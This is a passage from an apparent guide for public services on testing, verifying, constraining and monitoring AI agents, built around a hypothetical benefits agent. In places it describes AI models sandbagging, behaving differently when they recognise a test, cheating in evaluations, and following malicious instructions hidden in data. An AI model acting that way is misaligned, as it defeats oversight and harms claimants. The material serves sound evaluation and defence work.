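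Narrow claims seem the most useful of the three replies for a public body, because nobody has to believe a number that the tests can't support. But the service then has to keep cases outside the claim away from the agent, and such a case, for example a handwritten tenancy agreement, may arrive on the first day.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

A confidence interval covers only the chance variation from sampling test cases. It assumes that the test cases are like those the system will meet in use, and that the grader, human or automated, marks the results correctly. A lenient model grader, for instance, shifts the interval upwards without widening it.

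Testers often choose difficult scenarios, so the pass rate in testing can differ from the rate in live use. If the agent passes 98% of ordinary updates and 80% of difficult ones, a test with equal numbers of each would give 89%. But if 95% of live requests are ordinary, the live rate would be about 97%. A team that knows the live mix can correct for this difference, but not for situations it left out of the test.

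Test tasks can also be tidier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Performance also dropped substantially when the researchers judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the extrapolated horizons are estimates, not METR's measurements, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

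The test questions may also have appeared in the model's training data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks were public, and that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours that mattered most in 2025. A developer could improve its model's score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. To check for this, the benefits team can write new questions after the model's training has ended and compare its scores on the old and new questions. If the chat assistant gets 95% on questions from a published help page and 84% on equally hard new ones, the lower figure is the better guide to how it will handle questions it hasn't seen.

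A team can also use up its own test set. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reports trying many changes to a small agent and selecting the three that did best in early tests. On new tasks, two of them scored slightly worse than the original agent. The third gained 4.1 points, which was not enough to pass the study's test for a real improvement. By then, almost no unused tasks were left.

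Finally, a model that recognises a test might take more care than usual, or deliberately do badly so that people underestimate it. Reviewing its written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure gives only partial reassurance, even if the review finds none. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning in this way. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped to show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though it also found many cases of cheating.

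More runs don't help here, because the agent can recognise the test every time. The benefits team can run the same scenarios in two forms. In the first, the claimant is called "Test User 7" and lives at 1 Example Street. In the second, the name and address look ordinary and everything else is the same. If the agent skips the identity check in 3 of 300 runs of the first form and 15 of 300 runs of the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the team should base its estimate on the second. If the results match, the agent may still be responding to a clue that both forms share, such as a payroll tool that always replies instantly. The team can remove more of these clues by replaying old requests than by inventing cases, if it replaces the personal details but keeps the original typing errors and crooked scans.

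## Limiting behaviour that tests cannot cover

However many tests the benefits team runs, a claimant will eventually send the agent something unlike any of them. Researchers can so far prove only narrow properties of fairly small models, so a public body cannot prove what its model will do with every possible input. It has to rely mainly on restricting what the surrounding software lets the agent do, whatever the model outputs.

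### What researchers can prove about a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a stated range. For neural networks, the usual property is local robustness. An image classifier is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same class to x and to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. A proof of local robustness covers all such images, including those that testers never try.

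The leading tools calculate with ranges instead of single inputs. Suppose a model flags a claim when 2a − b is above 1. If a is between 1.0 and 1.2 and b is between 0.5 and 0.7, then 2a − b is between 1.3 and 1.9, so the model flags every such claim. In a real network, the tool repeats this calculation through many layers, and the calculated ranges become wider than the true ones. When they are too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and checks each one, but the number of cases can grow very quickly.

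An annual competition shows what neural network verification tools can feasibly do. In 2026, 13 tools had to prove each property or find a counterexample within a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

| Network | Parameters | Properties | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 proved, 662 disproved |
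| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
| Image classifier | 138 million | 18 | All proved |

The image classifier's properties cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. That set of problems dates from 2022, so the largest network has not grown since then. The number of teams has grown. Eight took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and 11 entered in 2026.

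Training for robustness also reduces accuracy. One image classifier, trained to resist changes of up to 2 on a 255-point colour scale, classified about 85% of ordinary images correctly, and the strongest tool could prove that it stayed correct under all such changes for only 60%. A similar network trained to resist changes of up to 8 classified only about 58% of ordinary images correctly. The organisers chose 60 properties of varying difficulty from these networks and four others, and the best tool settled 38.

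The proofs are only as reliable as the tools that produce them. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave only one. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that other software can check.

Text is harder to verify than images. The sentence classifier in the table takes each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, and each property covers a region containing several rewordings of one sentence. A counterexample is a point in that region, and may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method could certify the model's next word, or part of a word, in 20 of 50 samples for one very small size of change to its numerical inputs.

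Testers cannot check every possible text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 pieces, so just ten pieces can form about 10⁴⁷ different inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all in the worst case.

These methods could still help with the review model. If the model scores a claim by adding up 30 weighted details, the team can check that the weight on the gap between declared and payroll income is not negative. That would prove that a larger gap never lowers the score, which the metamorphic tests could check only one claim at a time.

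### Why nobody can prove that an assistant "advises fairly"

A proof needs a precise statement of what to prove. For the chat assistant, that would be a function that takes any question and answer and returns "fair" or "unfair". But the meaning of "advise fairly" depends on context, as do the agent goals that Mirto and colleagues discuss. For example, giving a shorter answer to someone who types three words than to a fluent writer could be fair if the short answer is easier to use, but unfair if it leaves out an exception that the person needed.

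The team can state parts of fairness formally, such as "changing the claimant's name does not change the stated income limit". But each part leaves something out, and parts can conflict, as the two fairness measures for the review model did. Even if the team proved that the system satisfied every part on its list, it would still have to argue that the list matched the meaning of "fairly".

### The undecidability argument

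Some researchers argue that verification is impossible in principle because of Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give an informal version of the proof:

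1. Suppose someone has a verifier that takes any program and correctly answers "always safe" or "not always safe".
2. Write a new program that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the new program's own code.
3. If the answer is "always safe", the new program does something unsafe. If the answer is "not always safe", it behaves safely.
4. The verifier is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

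This rules out a verifier that works for every program, but not proofs about particular ones. A program that only prints "Please ask a caseworker" never changes a payment, and anyone who reads it can prove that. Researchers can also build systems from parts they have already proved safe. The published version of the paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), recommends this approach.

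Limits on input size and running time also help. A network with a fixed input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a computer could in theory check them all. An agent that loops until its model outputs a stop signal might never finish, but a maximum number of steps guarantees that it finishes. This makes the agent's safety decidable in principle, though there may be far too many cases to check in practice.

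Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that chess has a finite number of positions, roughly 10⁴⁴, but no computer could go through them all. The paper also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system can be verified in principle. A public body can insist on a fixed version of a model, so the practical obstacles to verifying it are the model's size and the lack of a formal statement to prove.

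Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding alternative to verifying the model. A separate program checks each output as it appears and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The guarantee then depends on the check and the default, however unpredictable the model is. This works only where someone can write the check, which is easier to do for a payment than for advice.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

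Suppose the service now lets the benefits agent pay small arrears as well as update records. Its team writes three rules:

1. The agent may not change a claimant's record until that claimant has passed an identity check in the same run.
2. It may not make a payment above £500 unless a caseworker has approved that amount for that claimant.
3. It may propose at most 30 actions in a run.

Putting these rules in the agent's prompt would leave the model to decide whether to follow them. Instead, the team puts a checker between the agent and its tools. This is an ordinary program that receives each proposed call, looks at the log and the records, and returns "allow" or "block". The agent has no other route to the database or the payment system. Ms Lowe's request now goes like this:

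| Proposed action | What the checker finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Find Ms Lowe's claim | No rule restricts this | Allow |
| Save 14 Mill Lane | No identity check in the log | Block, and tell the agent why |
| Send a code to the phone on file | No rule restricts this | Allow; Ms Lowe types the code back |
| Save 14 Mill Lane | Ms Lowe has passed the check | Allow |
| Pay £620 in arrears | Above £500, with no approval | Block, and ask a caseworker |
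| Pay £620 in arrears | A caseworker has approved £620 for Ms Lowe | Allow |

Blocked actions count towards the limit of 30, so an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden call soon reaches it. The checker must get its facts from the tools and the claimant. If it accepted the agent's statement that "identity is confirmed", it would be no stronger a safeguard than the prompt.

The team also has to decide what happens if the checker crashes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) lets the original call go ahead, which makes sense in an experiment, but a benefits service should block the call. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) similarly advises denying actions by default when the approval system fails.

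Reddy and colleagues tested four such rules on simulated airline bookings. Without the rules, 78% of the agent's failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The rules raised the success rate of an older, cheap model from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test. The rules added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced their own conditions.

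In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a small language model to turn written policies into rules automatically. On the airline tasks, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The 66.3% figure assumes a strict reading of when the agent must ask for confirmation, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. The agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, yet it completed more tasks consistently.

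Such gains aren't guaranteed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which used the same family of tests, found no significant effect from its own checks. The benefits team should therefore run its scenarios with and without the checker before relying on an improvement.

### Verifying the checker

The checker is a short piece of ordinary code, so engineers can verify it much more easily than the model. A solver can look for contradictions between the checker's rules, as it did for the eligibility rules. AI can now do more of this work. Yu and colleagues describe VeriGuard, a system that generates code for a policy, passes it to a verifier and uses any counterexamples to repair the code until the proof succeeds. Someone still has to supply a formal contract for each policy, stating what its code must guarantee.

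AI can also write the verification tools. AI wrote the code for Vibecheck from its developers' plain-language instructions, and the tool came second in the 2026 competition. In the main track, it settled 3,108 properties, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers. These examples suggest that AI has reduced the work of producing code, proofs and verification tools, but they don't include a measurement of the saving for ordinary software. Deciding what to prove probably takes as much work as before.

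### Rules that block too much, and harm that breaks no rule

A checker enforces a rule even when the rule is bad. One policy in Yu and colleagues' tests required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that performed authentication, so no conversation could start. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, one rule blocked only calls that should have been blocked, but 95% of the calls blocked by another rule were legitimate.

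Some of these faults are easy to find. Yu and colleagues automatically check whether a rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it, and whether the rule refers to information that a tool doesn't receive. They also replayed rules over recorded runs and found that one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls in successful runs. The benefits team can replay rules over its test logs in the same way.

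Harm that breaks no rule is harder to prevent. Suppose Ms Lowe has left a violent partner, who still lives at her old address. She passes the identity check, and the agent saves her new address, 14 Mill Lane. As a precaution against fraud, it posts a confirmation to the old address with the new one printed on it, so her former partner could learn where she lives. Each action is ordinary, and the checker allows them all.

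Two payments of £450 on the same afternoon would also pass, although together they are well above £500. A daily limit for each claimant would prevent that, and a rule about old addresses would prevent the letter, but only if someone has thought to add them. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in banking tests with malicious instructions hidden in the data. The rules stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 tests the agent sent the attacker's requested payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

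Some monitors check the order of actions across a whole run. *VIGIL* (2026) describes one that uses a solver and can identify which call broke a rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests this approach on recorded attacks in which each call looks ordinary by itself. Broad rules about sequences can catch harm that nobody described exactly, but they also raise false alarms. In that study they fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends having other people write test scenarios independently, since those who wrote the rules are likely to overlook the same cases when they write the tests.

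### Narrower permissions and fixed workflows

The team can do without some rules by giving the agent less power. If it has no tool for changing bank details, nobody needs a rule about when it may change them. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and never more authority than the person it acts for. The benefits agent might have access to one claim at a time, with that access expiring when the run ends. Terminal 3, a company whose account appears in the framework, goes further by giving its payroll agent reference numbers in place of salaries and account details, which stay in separate secure hardware.

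Narrow permissions make the agent less useful. Yu and colleagues compared their rules with Progent, which uses a language model to write permissions for each task.

| Banking tests | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| Yu and colleagues' rules | 0% | 70.8% |

They tested a rival to their own system on only 16 ordinary tasks, and the difference between the two protected versions on those tasks could be due to chance. Both versions completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. For example, one customer asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. Yu and colleagues' rules blocked the payment because the customer had neither named that account nor paid it before.

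A fixed workflow sets the order of the agent's steps. An ordinary program sends the identity code, then has the model read the documents, then passes the figures to the rule checker. The model can misread a payslip, but it can't skip the identity check. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed worked like this. Fixed workflows handle unusual cases less well. For example, a claimant in a hostel with no tenancy agreement gets stuck at the step that requires one, and a caseworker has to take over.

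Making actions reversible reduces the harm from mistakes that aren't prevented. The service can keep the old address and hold letters for 24 hours, so that a caseworker can undo a change before any letters are sent. The hold delays everyone by a day, which may be too long for someone waiting for an urgent payment. Some effects can't be reversed, such as another person learning where a claimant lives.

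Stop controls end a run or turn off the agent. They should work from outside the agent, for example by cancelling its passwords, because an instruction to stop depends on the model following it. Stopping can leave a job half done, with the new address saved but the council tax office not told, so a caseworker must be able to see from the log what remains. The service also needs enough staff who still know how to do the work by hand.

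### Using no agent at all

IMDA notes that ordinary fixed software may serve some tasks better than an agent. A change of address is a good candidate. An online form can send the identity code, look up the postcode, check whether the claimant has crossed a council boundary and save the result without a language model. The team can test the form as a rule-based system and be far more certain of what it will do.

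The form can't read a crooked photograph of a tenancy agreement. The team could add a model that only extracts the address and shows it to the claimant for confirmation. An agent might be worth its risks in the remaining cases, where someone must decide which document to ask for next. If the form handles 36,000 of the 40,000 updates a year, the agent has to save enough work on the other 4,000 to justify its testing and supervision.

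### Human approval and its limits

An agent can save an address and send a letter within seconds, so a caseworker watching the log has very little time to intervene. The system therefore needs to block the action until the caseworker approves it. Richard and colleagues warn that the mere presence of an operator doesn't show that anyone is in control.

The number of cases matters as much. If caseworkers must approve all 40,000 updates a year, they have to check about 182 on each of 220 working days. One caseworker with six hours a day for this work has about two minutes per case. If comparing the documents properly takes five minutes, the service needs three caseworkers. If only 30% of updates need approval, one caseworker can check them in about four and a half hours a day, at five minutes each.

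Even with enough time, reviewers tend to trust an automated system too much, particularly when it has been reliable. This is called automation bias. Michigan reversed 44% of the fraud findings that involved an investigator, but the faulty rules that investigators could follow may explain many of these errors better than automation bias does.

IMDA suggests tracking how long reviewers take as well as how often they reject or change a proposal. Rejection rates alone can hide a large difference between reviewers. Suppose 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong. An attentive reviewer who catches 70% of the errors approves 98.6% of proposals, while a tired one who catches 40% approves 99.2%. These rates are almost the same, but over 40,000 updates the attentive reviewer misses 240 errors and the tired one misses 480. The team can measure this difference directly by planting known errors among the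 proposals, as it did when testing the handover.

The approval screen can help. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written reason for high-risk decisions. For Ms Lowe, the screen should show the two addresses, the result of the identity check and where the confirmation letter will go. Reviewers also have more time for each request if only serious, irreversible or unusual actions need approval.

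### Dayos and its three tiers

Dayos, a company that sells office automation software, describes such a scheme in IMDA's framework. Before Dayos replaced its own system for IT support requests, or tickets, with an agent, it scored each type of ticket on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The last column below applies the same idea to the benefits agent.

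| Share of tickets | Dayos examples | What the agent may do | A possible benefits equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks | Telling a claimant which documents have arrived |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to accounting categories | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve | Changing an address |
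| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing | Changing bank details |

Dayos says the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It has a commercial interest in the result, and its account doesn't include error rates or the cost of the engineers' reviews. The percentages also measure the number of tickets rather than their risk, so the 60% that the agent handles alone could still include some of the tickets where a mistake would do the most damage.

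Password resets show how that could happen. Dayos treats them as fully reversible, but if the agent gave an impostor access to an account, a second reset wouldn't undo whatever the impostor had already read or copied. An address change also looks easy to reverse, but the benefits team should keep it in the middle tier because nobody can recall a letter that has already arrived.

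## Deciding on release and keeping the evidence valid

Once the team has tested the benefits agent and limited what it can do, a senior official must decide whether to release it, hold it back or allow it to handle only some cases. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision so other people can check and challenge them.

### A small assurance case

Suppose the team wants the agent to handle simple changes of address. A caseworker will still approve each change, but the official wants to know how often the agent will propose the wrong address. The team tested it on 1,000 invented requests and on 300 old ones with their original scans. The table shows the resulting case beside one for the rule checker.

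| | Benefits agent | Rule checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It proposes the wrong address in fewer than 1% of cases | It gives the result that the written rule requires |
| Operating envelope | Moves within one council area; typed tenancy agreements; this version of the model, prompt and tools; no memory of earlier cases | This version of the program; claims made on or after 6 April; both figures entered in pounds |
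| Evidence | 4 wrong addresses in 1,000 invented requests and 2 in 300 old ones | Every boundary test passed, and a second programmer read the code |
| Argument | The test copy works like the live service, and the requests resemble live ones | The code only compares two figures with two limits, so a few tests can represent every household |
| Strongest objection | Invented documents are tidier than real ones | The form may collect the wrong figures |
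| Remaining doubt | Whether the rate stays below 1% with real documents | Whether applicants include joint accounts in "savings" |

Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence is specific to the system, conditions, sampled points and measures used. A team relying on that evidence has to show that all four correspond to live use. For the agent, the team can show that the version and tools are the same, and that reviewers compared each proposed address with the tenancy agreement, but it has weaker evidence that the sampled cases represent live use.

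Taken alone, the 1,000 invented requests support the claim, because the team can be 95% confident that the error rate on such requests is below about 0.9%. But from the 300 old requests, it can conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 2.1%. An official who accepts the objection about tidy documents should therefore reject the claim as written. The team could replay about 3,000 old requests, which would be enough to support the claim if the agent kept making errors at the same rate. It could also change the claim to "fewer than 2.5%" and let the official decide whether the caseworkers' approval makes that acceptable.

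Another 3,000 tests of the rule checker would add almost no evidence. The remaining uncertainty is about the form, so the team should watch some applicants fill it in.

### Why "the agent is safe" is too broad

To support the claim that the agent is safe, the team would need a list of every way it could cause harm, and no such list exists. The letter that revealed Ms Lowe's new address to her former partner broke no rule, and a tester who had not thought of that harm would have recorded a successful run. Any number of successful runs cannot prove the claim, because a single letter like this one would disprove it.

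The narrower claims that Richard and colleagues think testing could come to support fall into four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example for the benefits agent | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | It receives only moves within one council area | Tests of the program that sorts requests | How well it handles those moves |
| Correct trajectories | At least 97% of runs pass every policy check | Scored logs | Conditions that nobody wrote down |
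| Enforced constraints | It never pays more than £500 without approval | Proof that the checker blocks such payments, and tests for other routes | Two payments of £450 |
| Known variation | Two runs of the same request end the same way at least 95% of the time | Repeated runs with the same version, tools and starting memory | Requests that it gets wrong every time |

Only the third claim can reasonably contain the word "never", because ordinary software enforces it. The others need a rate.

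Makers of automated cars use the first kind of claim. They state the weather, road types and speeds that a car is designed for, then choose test scenarios within those conditions. Richard and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe a battlefield as fully. A benefits office can describe its conditions more easily because the law already sorts claimants into categories, though it specifies little about the documents they will send.

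A set of narrow claims doesn't establish the broad one. If the team is 95% confident in each of four claims, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%, and the set would still omit any harm nobody had thought of.

### Expiry conditions and owners

Some of the evidence will go out of date while the agent is in use. Richard and colleagues therefore propose that evidence should have defined expiry conditions, and that each remaining uncertainty should have an owner. For the benefits agent, the entries might include:

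- The 1,000 invented requests expire when the model, prompt or tools change, or after six months. The test lead owns them.
- The 300 old requests also expire if photographs rise above 5% of the documents that claimants send. The head of the document team watches that figure.
- The proof of the £500 limit expires when anyone edits the checker or gives the agent another route to the payment system. The lead engineer owns it.
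- The risk of a convincing forged tenancy agreement remains after all the tests. The head of fraud owns it, and can require extra checks.

Each owner on the list needs the authority and budget to act. Otherwise, they could be blamed for problems they can't fix. There also needs to be a consequence if the six months expire without new tests. For example, the service could automatically go back to having caseworkers handle every move.

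It is difficult to choose the conditions, such as whether a threshold should be 5% of documents or 10%. Richard and colleagues call this calibration and treat it as a primary unresolved problem, because nobody has established how much a system's behaviour must change before its owners should retest it, restore an earlier version or retire it. Their proposal borrows from aviation, nuclear energy and medicine, and they have not tried it on a working agent. The benefits team will have to start with rough thresholds and adjust them.

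### Paperwork and confirming evidence

Critics fear that assurance cases become paperwork. A team can fill in every row of the table and attach 500 pages of results without ever examining the argument. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of a case for an agent.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, also object to the timing of audits. They compared 13 frameworks for auditing AI and found that they rely mainly on documents, with little automation or continuous monitoring. An auditor who reviews an agent once a year can't keep up if the agent changes every week. They borrow their remedy from cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring of their defences. They link each claim to a control and to live evidence that the control works. Software uses the evidence to record a success or a failure, and the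 results are combined into a status for the whole system.

For the benefits agent, a program could check every night that an identity check was done before each address was saved. This is much better than auditing the same rule once a year, but automated checks can also become a formality. This one would keep passing even if confirmation letters were going to violent former partners, because it doesn't check where letters are sent.

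The other criticism is that a team trying to support a claim will look for favourable evidence. It might test five versions of a prompt, report only the best and explain away the failures. Lupo and colleagues ran this risk when they scored their own framework on a benchmark they had designed. The framework reached the level they call "posture-ready".

Teams can make this harder. Before testing, the benefits team can write down which result would make it withdraw the claim, such as 10 wrong addresses in 1,000. It can list every test it ran, including those on abandoned versions. It can also pay someone outside the team to argue against release, and give the official the full argument. None of this guarantees an honest case, but the official can also ask the team which result would have changed its recommendation, because if the team can't name one, the recommendation didn't depend on the tests.

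### What an outside assessor needs to see

An assessor from another organisation has less reason to want the agent released. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lists what such an assessor may need in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025):

- the requirements that define what the system does and where its use ends
- its inputs and outputs, such as training data and answers
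- the algorithm and its parameters
- the arrangements for monitoring, updating and repairing it
- the documents that describe how the organisation manages it

An assessor's access can range from documents alone to the system's full inner workings. An assessor who sees only the documents could notice that the benefits case never mentions former partners, but would have to trust the count of four wrong addresses. With the logs, the assessor could recount them. With access to the test copy, the assessor could put 200 new requests to the agent, which is the best check on this claim. The model's parameters would add little, because nobody can tell from them whether the model will misread a tenancy agreement.

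The supplier may refuse access to protect commercial secrets, and a public body that shares too much may expose personal data. One technical answer is a secure environment where an assessor can test a model without taking anything away. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined have piloted this. Without an agreement, outsiders have little power to get access. Even the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

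A public body has most leverage before it signs a contract, so it should secure the assessor's access then. Buckley (2026) makes a similar case in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* for energy, water and transport operators, most of which buy AI instead of building it. Buckley also suggests reusing assurance evidence so that buyers and suppliers don't have to repeat work. That is sensible for facts about the model itself, but a result from another service may not apply. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that the same system may be used with different data, workflows and degrees of human oversight.

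### The UK's plan for assurance firms

A public body that wants an outside assessor also has to judge whether the assessor is competent. More than 524 companies worked in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024, though independent assessors were a fairly small part of it. DSIT found that the quality of the market's services was unclear. Certificates for AI assurance skills existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

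In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT considered three remedies: certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with people. It thought that certifying processes too early could imply agreement on best practice where there was none, and that accrediting firms would have to rely on a small number of standards. The government committed to setting up a consortium to build a profession, defining the skills it needs, mapping the information assessors need, and creating an £11 million innovation fund.

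Progress has been slow, but the consortium did launch in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the consortium's industry group. BCS, the professional body that chairs the consortium, says the first-year products include a voluntary code of ethics, a process for registering practitioners, a skills framework and requirements on access to information. If the first year runs from the launch, these are due by about June 2027.

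techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way in September 2026. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, had opened a Centre for AI Measurement with support from the fund. The Centre then asked for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first, with a deadline of 9 October. DSIT had planned to open the fund's first round in spring 2026, but techUK was still describing it as opening for applications in September.

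Certifying people before processes seems right, since a process certificate is of little use if nobody competent applies the process. For now, a public body can't rely on a government-backed quality mark, but it can ask a firm for an earlier report, the names and experience of the people who will do the testing, and an example of a system the firm advised against releasing.

### Releasing in stages

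Evidence from the live service is better than an argument that a test copy closely resembles it. A staged release collects that evidence while mistakes are still few or harmless.

In silent running, the agent receives real requests and proposes actions, but nothing it does reaches a claimant. Staff handle the same requests as usual. Suppose the agent and the staff reach the same result on 940 of 1,000 requests. Reviewers examine the other 60 without knowing which results came from the agent. They find that the agent was wrong in 31 and the staff in 24, and that both results were acceptable in 5. Here "wrong" covers anything that someone would have to correct, from a bad address to an unclear note.

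The reviewers should also check some of the cases where the agent and the staff agreed, because counting only disagreements misses shared mistakes and makes both look more accurate than they are. If they check 100 and find 2 shared mistakes, about 19 of the 940 agreed cases are probably wrong. That brings the agent's total to about 50 errors, or 5%, and the staff's to about 43. The estimate of 19 is rough because it is based on only two mistakes.

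During silent running, the agent can't ask a claimant for a missing document and see the reply, and caseworkers don't practise approving its proposals. A small pilot tests both. For a month, the team might send a random half of one office's simple moves to the agent and leave the rest with caseworkers, which preserves the comparison that Amsterdam lost. The pilot should also use the arrangements planned for the full service. If caseworkers approve every change during the pilot but only a sample afterwards, the results will come from a safer service than the one claimants get, as they did in Robodebt's interim phase.

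A pilot of 400 requests without a serious failure still allows a rate of up to about 0.75%. That would be 300 serious failures in a year of 40,000 updates. The team should therefore widen use gradually, perhaps to 5% of simple moves, then 25%, then all of them, and write the conditions for stopping before it begins:

- One case is enough to stop the agent if it discloses an address to the wrong person or changes a payment without approval.
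- The service returns to the previous stage if errors reach the weekly alarm level, or if caseworkers catch fewer than 80% of the mistakes planted to test them.
- New cases go to staff if proposals wait more than two days for approval.

Someone on duty needs the authority to stop the agent without calling a meeting. Richard and colleagues describe the decision to put an agent into service as "a continuing act", so the official should confirm each stage and keep reviewing the last one.

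### A weekly check of 200 cases

Suppose that after release, experts check 200 randomly chosen cases each week. At the 5% error rate measured during silent running, they should find about 10 errors, but chance alone will produce 7 in one week and 13 in another. The team has to decide how many errors in a week should raise an alarm.

It might accept one false alarm in 20 weeks. By the usual approximation, the check would then catch a rise from 5% to 10% in any given week about 88% of the time. Errors come in whole numbers, so the team can't hit one in 20 exactly. The nearest rule within that limit is an alarm at 16 or more errors, with these exact chances:

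| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 6% | 15% |
| 7% | 33% |
| 10% | 86% |

If the error rate doubles, the team has a 98% chance of finding out within two weeks. A rise to 7% is much easier to miss. Combining four weeks of results, with an alarm at 51 errors in 800 cases, would catch that rise about 77% of the time with roughly the same risk of a false alarm, but the team would have to wait a month. The baseline also matters, as the second row shows. If the normal rate was really 6% all along, the team would get a false alarm about every seven weeks and might start ignoring the alarms.

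A running total, known as CUSUM, can catch slow changes sooner. Each week the team subtracts an allowance, say 12, from the number of errors and adds the result to the total, which is reset to zero if it goes negative. Weeks with 14, 15 and 14 errors would not reach a weekly alarm level of 16, but the total would grow to 2, 5 and 7. The team sets the alarm level for the total by simulating ordinary weeks.

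Some monitoring tools update their baseline for normal behaviour as they run. If the error rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month, such a tool may keep treating the latest month as normal. Richard and colleagues recommend pairing these tools with a fixed reference, which here would be the 5% error rate measured before release.

The weekly check of 200 cases takes about 17 hours of expert time, at five minutes a case, and covers roughly a quarter of the week's 770 updates. It is very unlikely to catch rare disasters. If one case in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the sample has only a 2% chance of including one. The policy checks need almost no resources to run, so the team should run them on every log.

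### What should trigger a retest

If the team waits for errors to rise before retesting, some claimants will already have suffered from them. The team can often retest earlier because it knows that something has changed.

| Change | Rule checker | Review model | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law | Rewrite the expected results and run every test | Measure errors on claims judged under the new law | Ask every question that the change affects | Rerun the affected scenarios, including those where it should stop |
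| The data or the users | Compare a sample of records with documents | Measure errors again for each group | Add recent questions to the test set | Replay recent requests |
| The supplier's model | No retest | Full test if a supplier provides it | Full test, and check the grader again | Full test with repeated runs |
| The tools | Test any new connection | Full test if new details reach the model | Test it as an agent if it can now act | Full test, including attacks through the new tool |
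| Memory | No retest | No retest | Test a series of conversations if it remembers users | Compare it with a copy that has no new memories |

The date of a change in the law is known in advance, but a supplier may update its model without telling anyone. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of support requests to the right department on Monday but, after such an update, only 71% on Wednesday. The benefits team should ask its supplier for a fixed version and for notice before that version is withdrawn. It can also run a small set of scenarios every day. By Bhardwaj's formula, about 48 runs before an update and 48 after would detect a fall from 93% to 71% nine times in ten. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% equally reliably would take about 470 runs before and 470 after.

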